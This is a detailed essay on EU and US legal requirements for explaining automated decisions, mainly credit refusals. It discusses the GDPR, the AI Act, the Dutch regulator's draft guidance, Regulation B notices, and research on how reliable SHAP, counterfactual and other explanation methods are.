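Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The CJEU established this in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The agency then has to explain the score, so Dun & Bradstreet could not avoid this duty just by arguing that it only supplied a score and that the phone operator made the decision. The rule is practical because a phone company or bank that buys a score may not know how the agency calculated it.

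If a loan officer gives real weight to other information, the decision may fall outside the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. Two newer EU laws cover some of these cases.

Article 18 of the revised Consumer Credit Directive applies from 20 November 2026. It covers any assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. The consumer can ask the lender for an explanation of the assessment, which must cover the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also give their own view and request a review of the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses an application must also tell the consumer, where relevant, that it used automated processing, and how to contest the result. The article has no wording equivalent to the CJEU's "actually applied", although a court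 would presumably not accept a false explanation as clear.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a significant decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* confirms that systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness are high-risk. But Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right, so for consumer credit it will probably add little to the GDPR and Article 18. Article 86 matters more for decisions such as hiring, where a manager may make the final choice from a list that software has ranked.

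The date Article 86 applies is uncertain. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, this moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and access to essential services, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* specifies that the new dates are for the requirements in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on that reading it kept the original date and already applies. However, the article that defines high-risk systems is in Section 1 of Chapter III, so a company could argue that there are no high-risk systems to explain until that definition applies. That argument has some force, and an applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone before December 2027.

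### A regulator's doubts about SHAP and LIME

In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority published a 31-page draft on how organisations should explain automated decisions under the GDPR. It goes into more technical detail than the judgment. As Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) describes it, organisations would owe people two explanations. The first is general, and people should get it before the decision, for example while filling in an application form. The second is about their own case, and they can request it afterwards. It has to include:

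- the personal data that served as factors in the decision
- the essential elements of the algorithm, such as the weight of each factor in this decision and any intermediate scores
- the relationship between the data and the outcome.

PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) reports that the draft names SHAP and LIME as ways to calculate the weights, and counterfactual explanations as an alternative. But the authority doesn't think any of them is sufficient alone. It cites an interdisciplinary study that found no available technique explains a decision completely enough for the person to check it, so organisations may have to add information.

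The authority takes an even stricter view of what it calls opaque models, which include large neural networks. It considers no technique good enough to explain them, and tells organisations to check before deploying one whether they can meet their duty to explain. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026) concludes that organisations using opaque models are unlikely to comply.

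This seems to go further than the CJEU did. If telling someone how different data would have changed the result can be enough, an opaque model isn't an obstacle in itself, because a lender can run any model on different data. The authority could rightly object that a single counterfactual leaves out most of what influenced the decision, but the CJEU asked for a concise explanation and rejected a full account of the steps.

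One of the draft's examples shows both the value of counterfactuals and the danger of letting the lender choose them. A Finnish lender's system automatically refused a man a loan. When he asked for an explanation, he learned that he would have received the loan if he had been a woman, or if his first language had been Swedish. If the lender had told him only that a higher income would have led to approval, that might also have been true, but he would have had no reason to suspect discrimination.

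The draft also rejects a language model's explanations of its own answers. If a model answers "3" when asked for the root of 9, and adds that 3 times 3 is 9, the addition justifies the answer but doesn't describe how the model produced it. Such explanations helped Mayne and colleagues' judges on average, but an applicant needs to know whether the reasons in a particular letter are true, so the authority is right not to rely on the model's own explanation.

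The authority follows an Amsterdam court that found "may", "could" and "possibly" too unclear for an explanation. Its example of a bad letter says that the applicant scored high on "FEAT_1_V.0.1". The better version says that the requested loan amount had the greatest impact. This is easier to read, but it removes any sign of uncertainty, even though another attribution method or another reference might have put a different factor first.

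None of these accounts mentions a minimum score or a required faithfulness test. The consultation closed on 26 May 2026, and the authority planned to publish final guidance later that year, according to *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, CPDP's notice for a workshop on the draft.

### The Uber fine

The same authority has fined Uber €824,990,000 for its handling of drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber's system automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were blocked. The case began with complaints from 171 drivers in France. *Automated decisions* (2026), from CNIL, the French data protection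 authority, adds that the suspensions counted as automated decisions because no human took part.

Uber disputes this. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* quotes a spokesperson who called the fine disproportionate and said the company's policies include human reviews. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

Uber's €825m fine shows that breaking the GDPR's rules on automated decisions can be expensive. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) puts it at almost 2% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025. The authority found that Uber shouldn't have made the decisions automatically and that it told drivers too little about them. Neither finding required the authority to decide whether an explanation matched what the system had done, so we can learn much less from the fine about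 the quality of explanations.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, and the duty applies whether a person or a model makes the decision. It comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and the details are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers. A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either state the specific principal reasons in an adverse action notice or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough.

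The official interpretation of Regulation B has the clearest accuracy standard of these rules. The reasons a lender gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and a lender that uses a scoring system can't leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The first requirement concerns precision, and the second concerns recall of the principal reasons. The interpretation also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

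The notice can still be quite uninformative. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short, and it needn't explain how the factor affected the score. An applicant whose notice lists "number of recent inquiries" doesn't learn whether one fewer would have been enough.

The interpretation also describes two ways to pick the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants. The factors on which the applicant falls furthest short become the reasons. Take an invented applicant, where more points are better:

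| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, narrow passes | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 20 | 32 | 12 | 50 | 30 |
| Credit inquiries | 15 | 35 | 20 | 38 | 23 |

The applicant's main problem is the inquiries when the comparison is with people who narrowly passed, and the credit history when it is with everyone. As with Shapley values, the answer depends on the reference input. The official interpretation accepts both comparisons, so a lender that gave only the top reason could lawfully give either one.

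Other methods are acceptable if their results are "substantially similar" to those of either method. This is the closest any of these rules comes to a measurable test, such as counting how often two methods name the same four factors. But the interpretation doesn't specify how similar the results must be. The two methods were also designed for scorecards, which give separate points for each factor. A neural network doesn't, so the lender must first calculate a substitute. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* stays close to the first method because its references are applicants who narrowly passed. Nair and colleagues' imaginary applicant, at the 75th percentile of every feature, corresponds to neither average, so a lender that used it would have to show that the resulting reasons were substantially similar.

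Under Regulation B, a mechanical, electronic or clerical error in a notice isn't a violation if the lender didn't intend it and had reasonable procedures to prevent it. The lender must correct the error as soon as possible after discovering it. A software fault that printed the wrong reason code might qualify, but a lender probably couldn't use this defence for an attribution method it knew was a rough approximation.

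In a 2022 circular, the CFPB stated that lenders can't use an algorithm so complex that they are unable to give specific and accurate reasons. It warned in a footnote that after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate a model, that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, and that this may be impossible for some models. In a second circular, in 2023, it told lenders not to tick the nearest reason on its sample form if that didn't reflect the real one.

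The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, so there is no longer an official statement that lenders must validate an explanation method. The practical difference may be small, because the regulation and its official interpretation still require accurate reasons, and it is hard to see how a lender could know its reasons were accurate without some validation. The CFPB's 2026 changes to Regulation B also left the notice duty in place. The proposal behind those changes mainly concerned whether a lender is liable for policies that have a discriminatory effect without discriminatory intent.

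### California and Colorado

Some states have added duties that aren't limited to credit. California's privacy agency completed its rules in September 2025. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, healthcare and loans. Businesses that already use such systems have until January 2027 to comply. When a consumer asks, the business must explain why it used the system and what the outcome was. It must also explain enough of the logic for the consumer to understand how the system turned their data into a result, though it can withhold trade secrets.

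The rules will apply to fewer loan refusals than this suggests, because they are part of California's consumer privacy law, which exempts much of the data that federal financial privacy and credit reporting laws already cover. For a typical bank loan, Regulation B remains the more important rule.

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that would have required companies to give the principal reasons for an adverse decision and say how much an AI system contributed to it. The state replaced it in 2026 with a narrower law, SB 26-189. From January 2027, a company that uses an automated system in refusing someone must give a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. Describing the system's role is easier than giving the principal reasons, but it gives the person less to contest.

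### Explanations as evidence

A letter that satisfies Regulation B doesn't automatically count as reliable evidence in court. Suppose an applicant sues a lender in US federal court for discrimination, and the applicant's expert witness uses SHAP to argue that the applicant's postcode led to the refusal. If the lender objects that SHAP is unreliable, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the applicant to show that the testimony is more likely than not the product of reliable methods, reliably applied to the facts of the case.

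Judges decide this with the help of factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court case about whether a drug caused birth defects:

- whether anybody can test the method, and whether anybody has
- whether it has been through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards control how people use it
- whether the relevant experts generally accept it.

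A judge can give some factors more weight than others, or consider different ones, and no particular error rate leads to exclusion. The factors are still more demanding than the duties to explain, because they concern how anyone knows that a method works. For example, the lender's expert could point out that SHAP is well known and widely published but has no shared standard for choosing the reference.

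Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so it doesn't cover a machine's output when a party presents it without an expert. For example, a lender might offer a printout of reasons as proof of why it refused an applicant. The lender can currently authenticate the printout by describing the process that produced it and showing that the process gives accurate results. A proposed Rule 707 would also require machine-generated evidence to meet the same reliability requirements as expert testimony, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. The federal judiciary's rules committee published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until 16 February 2026. The rule isn't in force, and under the usual timetable for federal rules it couldn't take effect before December 2027.

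## Using explanation scores to review a single decision

A court that asks for an explanation method's error rate gets an average over many cases. A method that finds the main reason for 90% of refusals may still have missed the main reason the suing applicant was refused, and the average doesn't show whether it did.

Lau and Biedermann (2020), in *Assessing AI Output in Legal Decision-Making with Nearest Neighbors*, discuss the same problem for AI decisions themselves. Precision and recall describe how a system performs overall, but a judge who receives a risk score for one defendant has to decide how far to trust that score. They compare the judge's position to that of an appeal court, which could look up how often a trial court's decisions have been reversed. Nobody would accept a ruling based on that figure alone, so the appeal court has to consider the decision itself.

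Lau and Biedermann doubt that an AI system's own account can fill this gap. In 2011 IBM's Watson played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and had to name a US city whose two largest airports are named after a Second World War hero and a battle. The answer was Chicago, but Watson said Toronto. IBM explained that Watson had learned to give little weight to category names such as "U.S. Cities", and that the Toronto in Canada has a baseball team in the American League. They accept that this explanation is probably accurate, but find it unsatisfying because it doesn't make Toronto a good answer. That seems too harsh, since a reviewer could learn from the explanation that Watson largely ignored the one fact that ruled Toronto out.

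Their objection to confidence scores is stronger. Watson gave its answer "Toronto" a confidence of about 30%, and nobody outside the system could say how that differed from 20% or 40%. A tester could collect all the answers with 30% confidence and check whether about 30% were right. This would give the number a meaning, but again only as an average over many answers.

### Looking up the closest precedent

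Lau and Biedermann propose a check that resembles how lawyers use precedents. Their *nearest-neighbour analysis* turns each case into a list of numbers and finds the training case closest to the new one. The reviewer then compares the known outcome of that training case with the system's output for the new case.

| Closest past case | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Similar, with an outcome that matches the system's output | The check gives no reason for doubt |
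| Similar, with a different outcome | The new case is borderline, or the system draws its decision boundary badly |
| Not similar | The system has little experience of such cases, so the reviewer should be sceptical |

One use is in US civil litigation, where each side must hand over documents that the other side has requested and is entitled to see. Lawyers often label some examples and let software sort the rest. Suppose a document turns up that the software wrongly held back. If the lawyers had labelled a very similar document as irrelevant, they may have trained the software poorly. If they had labelled it as relevant, the missing document was probably a borderline case, and even good software makes some errors. If they had labelled nothing similar, the examples may not have represented the whole collection. The method works well here because people can read both documents and judge whether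 they are alike.

This check is less convincing for predictions of reoffending, where Lau and Biedermann suggest looking at whether the most similar past defendant reoffended. One person's outcome is weak evidence about a probability. Suppose that 30% of defendants with a certain record reoffend, and a tool correctly rates them as low risk. The closest past defendant will have reoffended in 30% of these cases, and the check will cast doubt on a correct score. Lau and Biedermann mention that a reviewer can look at more neighbours, which makes this error much less likely. With 20 neighbours, the chance that most of them reoffended is under 2%.

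The method also needs a measure of distance between cases. Lau and Biedermann would use the one inside the risk tool, but many models don't contain one. A regression, for example, adds up weighted features without comparing the defendant with anybody. The reviewer then has to choose the features and their scales, and a different choice can produce a different neighbour. In credit, the lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so the closest applicant with a known outcome may be someone quite different, whose application was good enough for approval.

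Forensic comparison, by contrast, aims to identify the single person who left a mark, so the neighbours are rival candidates. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, the FBI attributed a fingermark on a bag of explosive devices to Brandon Mayfield, whose print was fourth of 20 on its computer's list. The mark came from Ouhnane Daoud. Researchers in Lausanne later compared it with over 1.2 million prints. Daoud's print came first with a similarity score of 14,153, but the runner-up scored 14,083, half a percent less. Lau and Biedermann want courts to hear about such close rivals and to ask why the examiner rejected them.

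It would also be useful to ask how close the second reason in an explanation came to the first. For the refused applicant in the Wells Fargo example, the explanation attributed about 60% of the gap to credit history and 31% to inquiries, so the main reason had a clear lead under that reference. If the shares had been 31% and 30%, a letter that gave only the main reason would not have shown how close the second was.

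Nearest-neighbour analysis compares a decision with past outcomes, so it can't show whether the reasons in a letter are the real ones. A match also gives false reassurance if the past outcomes reflect biased treatment. Lau and Biedermann offer the analysis only as extra information and stress that people still have to decide what to do with the result.

### Two true reasons that miss the best correction

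Shanklin and colleagues examine the reasons themselves, using the procedure that Nair and colleagues proposed at Wells Fargo. The procedure groups related features into factors and calculates each factor's Shapley value. The adverse action notice then lists the factors with the largest values. This amounts to scoring every possible notice by the average Shapley value of the factors it lists, so one can ask whether that score is appropriate for a refusal letter.

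Their counterexample has four factors. A short credit history and high card use raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when both are present. Overdue payments add 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever the other factors are.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in the score if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High card use | 2 | 4 |
| Overdue payments | 3 | 3 |
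| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The Shapley values split the joint effect equally, so a notice with two reasons lists overdue payments and inquiries. But correcting either of the other two factors would lower the score more than correcting either of these. Suppose the lender approves anyone whose score is at most 6 above the reference, and this applicant is 9.5 above it. Correcting card use alone would bring the applicant to 5.5, which is low enough for approval. Correcting overdue payments alone would bring them only to 6.5, and correcting inquiries alone only to 7. If the record of high card use is a mistake, correcting it would reverse the decision, but the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

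Other metrics would choose a different notice. These are the scores of three possible pairs, in log-odds:

| Factors named | Average Shapley value (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdue payments and inquiries | 2.75 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Card use and overdue payments | 2.5 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Credit history and card use | 2 | 4 | 5.5 |

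Comprehensiveness scores the second pair higher, and that pair would at least lead the applicant to check card use. Sufficiency matches the Shapley values, because overdue payments and inquiries count most against the applicant by themselves.

Shanklin and colleagues use the purposes of the notice as a guide. Congress wanted notices to discourage discrimination by forcing lenders to explain themselves, and to help people improve their applications or correct errors. The goal of helping people correct errors counts against the Shapley ranking in this example. But ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can fail too, as it did with the duplicated late payment, where removing either copy barely changed the score. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't propose a replacement, but conclude that a lender using the Shapley ranking has to explain why it suits a notice.

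A lender could avoid this failure by naming all four factors, the most that would be helpful according to Regulation B's official interpretation. It could also treat history and card use as a single factor, which would then have a value of 4 and rank first. Neither remedy works in general, because a large model has many more factors and the lender may not know which of them interact.

### A reference close to approval

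The notice also depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with. Nair and colleagues discuss several references, including the point on the decision boundary closest to the refused applicant, but their worked example uses a hypothetical applicant at the 75th percentile. The Shapley values divide up the gap between the refused applicant and this reference, and about 93% of that gap lies on the approved side of the threshold. The applicant wanted to know why the lender refused them, but the attribution mostly explains why they fall short of an excellent applicant.

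Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the boundary, in the direction of the refused applicant. A notice explains why the lender refused someone instead of approving them, so the comparison should be with the standard for approval. Regulation B's comparison with applicants who narrowly passed also uses that standard. Such a reference also shows the applicant what they lacked for approval, which serves the notice's educational purpose.

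This is a good argument against the 75th-percentile reference, but it doesn't show which reference should replace it. One narrowly approved applicant may differ from the refused applicant only in inquiries, and another only in credit history, so comparing the refused applicant with each would produce a different main reason for the refusal. Averaging over many narrowly approved applicants makes the result depend less on any one of them.

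### Testing the tools that lenders can buy

Many lenders get their explanations from commercial software. Blattner and Spiess (2023) tested such tools with FinRegLab, a US non-profit research organisation, in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*. Seven companies, including Fiddler, H2O.ai and Zest AI, offered tools for the study. The researchers added their own versions of open-source methods, including LIME, SHAP and permutation importance. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among applicants and measures how much the model's accuracy falls.

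All the tools had to explain the same models, including a logistic regression, a small neural network, a model made of many decision trees, and a large neural network with hundreds of features. Four companies also contributed models of their own. The training data were real credit bureau records for a representative sample of US consumers from 2009 to 2017.

Nobody knew the true reasons for the models' refusals, so the researchers used two indirect tests of fidelity. First, they checked whether the model also tended to refuse other applicants who resembled the refused one on the features named in the explanation. Second, they changed those features in a favourable direction and measured how far the predicted probability of default fell. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen features and with closely correlated ones.

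The comparison with correlated features is a stricter test than the one with random features. Suppose improving the two named features lowers an applicant's predicted probability from 0.40 to 0.25. If improving two random features lowers it only to 0.38, the tool has found features that matter to the prediction. But if improving two features closely correlated with the named ones lowers it to 0.26, the tool has found the right group of related features without clearly identifying which of them matter.

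Some tools explained individual refusals better than both comparisons, while others did no better than correlated or even random features. The good tools tended to do well on both simple and complex models. The poor ones did badly even on simple models, and the gap between the best and worst tools was larger for complex models. These results support using a tested tool, but not assuming that any product on the market, or any implementation of SHAP, will work well enough.

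Blattner and Spiess also measured whether the tools gave the same reasons for the same applicant. The tools with high fidelity largely did, particularly once the researchers accounted for correlations between features. For example, a complex model may have separate features for mortgage payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late. If one tool names the 30-day feature and another names the 60-day feature, both still identify late mortgage payments as a reason. These results are more encouraging than Krishna and colleagues' findings of widespread disagreement, and they suggest that reviewers should compare groups of related features. Some agreement is expected, though, because tools that do well on the same fidelity tests will often have picked similar features.

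Fidelity didn't guarantee useful advice. The researchers asked whether a rejected applicant could feasibly gain approval within a year by acting on the reasons given. Changing only a few features was unlikely to be enough, even with the best tools, but improving broader groups of related features sometimes was.

The study's results don't apply directly to a particular refusal letter. Its tests compare tools with each other and with simple baselines, so they can't confirm that the named features were the most important ones. Lenders can't look up the products they use because the researchers kept the companies' results anonymous. The researchers also had to hide some feature names from the companies, so they didn't test how lenders turn features into the standard reasons that applicants read. Even if a tool correctly identified 60-day mortgage arrears, the lender could still give only "credit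 history" as the reason in the letter.

### What a surprising explanation proves

Even a correct explanation may not help someone reverse a decision. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) distinguish contesting a decision from *recourse*, which is advice on how to get a better decision next time. An applicant who contests a refusal claims that it was wrong, whereas recourse assumes it was correct.

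A decision can be incorrect by the lender's own standards in two ways. Suppose the lender wants to refuse people whose probability of default is above 25%. If the true probability for people with this applicant's features is 20%, the refusal is *epistemically* incorrect, because the model overestimated the risk. If this particular applicant would have repaid, the refusal is *normatively* incorrect, even if the model estimated the probability perfectly.

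Many people expect explanations to expose such errors by revealing something that conflicts with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues analyse three conflicts of this kind and prove that each implies an error only somewhere near the applicant, even if the applicant's common-sense rule is correct:

| What the explanation shows | What the applicant expects | What follows if the applicant's rule is correct |
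|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual: a tiny change leads to approval | Very similar people get the same decision | One of the two decisions is wrong, possibly the approval |
| LIME: more income increases the predicted risk | More income never increases the risk | Some nearby probability is wrong, perhaps without affecting any decision |
| Anchor: certain facts almost always lead to refusal | Other facts are enough for approval | Some nearby people who fit both descriptions get the wrong decision |

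The Wells Fargo applicant was refused with three credit inquiries and would have been approved with two. They could argue that one inquiry shouldn't make such a difference. The lender could accept this and reply that its mistake was to approve people with two. The applicant's argument is also hard to defend close to a threshold, since any lender that approves some people and refuses others has to treat some nearly identical applicants differently.

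For LIME, the proof also requires the surrogate to fit well enough. Let $w$ be LIME's weight for the feature and $s$ the feature's standard deviation among LIME's samples. If the weight has the wrong sign, the model is definitely wrong somewhere nearby when

$$\text{mean squared error of the surrogate} < w^2 s^2$$

The samples must also stay within the neighbourhood, and their features must vary independently. With a weight of 0.2 in the wrong direction and a standard deviation of 0.5, the limit is 0.01, so LIME's typical error must be below 0.1, or 10 percentage points of default probability. This is one of the few cases where a fidelity score has a justified pass mark. But passing it proves only that the model gets some probability near the applicant wrong, as almost every model does.

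An anchor may not do any better. If a certain income were always enough for approval, an applicant who had it could use the rule and their payslips to show that a refusal was a mistake, without needing an anchor. But such rules usually have exceptions. A high salary, for example, may not make up for large debts.

### Evidence that could reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues recommend three other kinds of evidence. One is *predictive multiplicity*, which means that equally good models disagree about the applicant. Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random numbers it starts from. A lender could train 100 models with different choices, keep to the same standard of accuracy, and count how many would approve the applicant. The score is the smaller of the two shares:

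$$\hat\theta = \min(\text{share that approve},\ \text{share that refuse})$$

If 35 models approve and 65 refuse, $\hat\theta$ is 0.35. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the probability of an epistemically incorrect decision is at least the true value that $\hat\theta$ estimates. They assume that the applicant's data are correct and that the lender has no good reason to prefer its own model.

The theorem concerns a model picked at random, before anyone knows its decision, so it doesn't imply a 35% chance that this refusal is wrong. If refusal is correct for this applicant, the 35% of models that approve are wrong and the lender's is right. If approval is correct, the other 65% are wrong, including the lender's. At least 35% of the models are wrong in either case, but a reviewer can't tell from the score which decision is correct. The score does show that the outcome depended heavily on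 arbitrary choices, which is a good reason for a person to look at the case again. A score of zero wouldn't prove that the decision was right either, because models trained on the same flawed data can all make the same mistake.

Incorrect data give the applicant a much stronger case. Suppose one of the Wells Fargo applicant's three inquiries belongs to somebody with the same name, and the model would have approved the application with only two. The lender would then have to question its own model to defend the refusal. To make this case, the applicant has to see the data the lender used and find out what the model would have decided with the correct values. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore propose *what-if access*, which would let people run the model on a limited number of inputs they choose.

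An accurate list of reasons still helps the applicant decide which entries to check first. The two-reason notice in Shanklin and colleagues' example left out card use, so the applicant might not have known to check it.

The remaining kind of evidence is facts the model never considered. For example, an applicant with a short credit history may have recently moved from another country, where they repaid loans for ten years. A student whose essay was flagged by a cheating detection program could show earlier drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that ideal models make no more mistakes on average when they use additional evidence, and argue that such evidence should be able to overturn a decision.

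The proof assumes that the additional evidence is available for everyone, but applicants will mostly send in what helps them. The lender also has no model that includes the new facts, so a person has to judge how much they matter. The evidence is therefore hard to score, but it is often the only way to show that a conclusion about someone is wrong even though it was calculated correctly.

All of this would cost lenders money, and what-if access might expose trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that a right to contest decisions means little without such information, and that a lender that can't provide it perhaps shouldn't automate the decision. They add that the GDPR arguably already gives people rights to this information, although no court has confirmed this reading in full.

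### Enough to start a review

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) are more hopeful about explanations, partly because they require an explanation to provide only enough evidence to trigger a review, not enough to overturn the decision. By that standard, an explanation that suggests an error in a case close to the applicant's can be useful even though it doesn't prove that the decision about the applicant was wrong.

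The best case for using counterfactuals is to challenge discrimination. If a hiring system rejected someone but would have offered them an interview had they been white, with everything else the same, that person has strong grounds to object. They don't need to show that the model misjudged their ability, because using race was wrong in itself. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside ethical objections of this kind, so their proofs don't count against this use of counterfactuals.

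Other cases need more than the counterfactual. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and was rejected by employers after personality tests. A counterfactual could show that he would have got an interview with a better test result, but he would still have had to show that his illness caused the result and that it had little or no bearing on his ability to do the job.

The person also needs the right counterfactual, and the one that helps them contest a decision is rarely the one that helps them improve. To improve, they need to know about things they can change, such as work experience, but discrimination is usually based on things they can't. The smallest change that reverses a decision may be one more year of experience, even if a change of race would also have reversed it. Huang and Grote argue that the applicant should be able to rely on either counterfactual.

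Checking one protected attribute at a time isn't enough. A model might reject a Black woman and still reject her if she were either white or a man, but accept her if she were both. Two yes-or-no attributes allow three combinations of changes, and five allow 31. A model can also discriminate without using race, for example through postcodes in a segregated city. Changing the recorded race then has no effect, so the person would need to test the postcode too.

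Like Freiesleben and colleagues, Huang and Grote propose letting people query the model a limited number of times with changes they choose themselves. They also concede that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation, so the two papers disagree less than it first appears. Explanations can help people decide what to challenge, and in some discrimination cases they can be the main evidence. But people will usually need other evidence to show that a prediction was inaccurate.

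### What a reviewer could ask for

A lender might defend a refusal letter by saying that its explanations have a faithfulness score of 0.85. A reviewer should first ask which metric produced the number, what the lender put in place of removed features, how many it removed at a time, and how a random explanation scores under the same settings. If random explanations score 0.80, 0.85 is not impressive. The reviewer should also ask for the score of the explanation in this letter, since 0.85 may be an average over thousands of refusals.

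The lender should name the reference input and give a reason for choosing it. It could then generate the explanation again using another defensible reference, such as the average of applicants who narrowly passed. If the main reason stays the same, the reviewer can rely on it more. If it changes from credit history to inquiries, the letter should at least mention both.

Error rates have to come from cases where the lender knows the true cause of the decision, such as refusals by a model trained to depend on a planted branch code. The reviewer should ask for the results on cases like the one under review, as Lau and Biedermann recommend for fingermarks of poor quality. Suppose the method found the planted cause in 180 of 200 refusals, but in only 10 of the 20 where the applicant had a short credit history. For another applicant with a short credit history, the 50% rate is more relevant than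 the overall 90%, but it is also much less certain, because 10 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 30% to 70%.

The reviewer can compare results under different metrics to see what the lender can fairly claim. If the named factors score well on sufficiency but poorly on comprehensiveness, they were enough to produce the refusal, but the applicant might still be refused after correcting them, and the letter could say so. If they score no better than random factors on either metric, the reviewer has little reason to accept them as the main reasons.

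Access to the model is the most valuable of the things to request, because it lets the reviewer check a disputed claim directly. The reviewer can correct a wrong entry, change a protected attribute together with likely stand-ins for it, or run other equally accurate models on the same file. They also need the version of the model that made the decision and the applicant's data as the lender held it at the time. An applicant may be limited to a few queries, but that limit is less necessary for a court or regulator that can examine the model confidentially.
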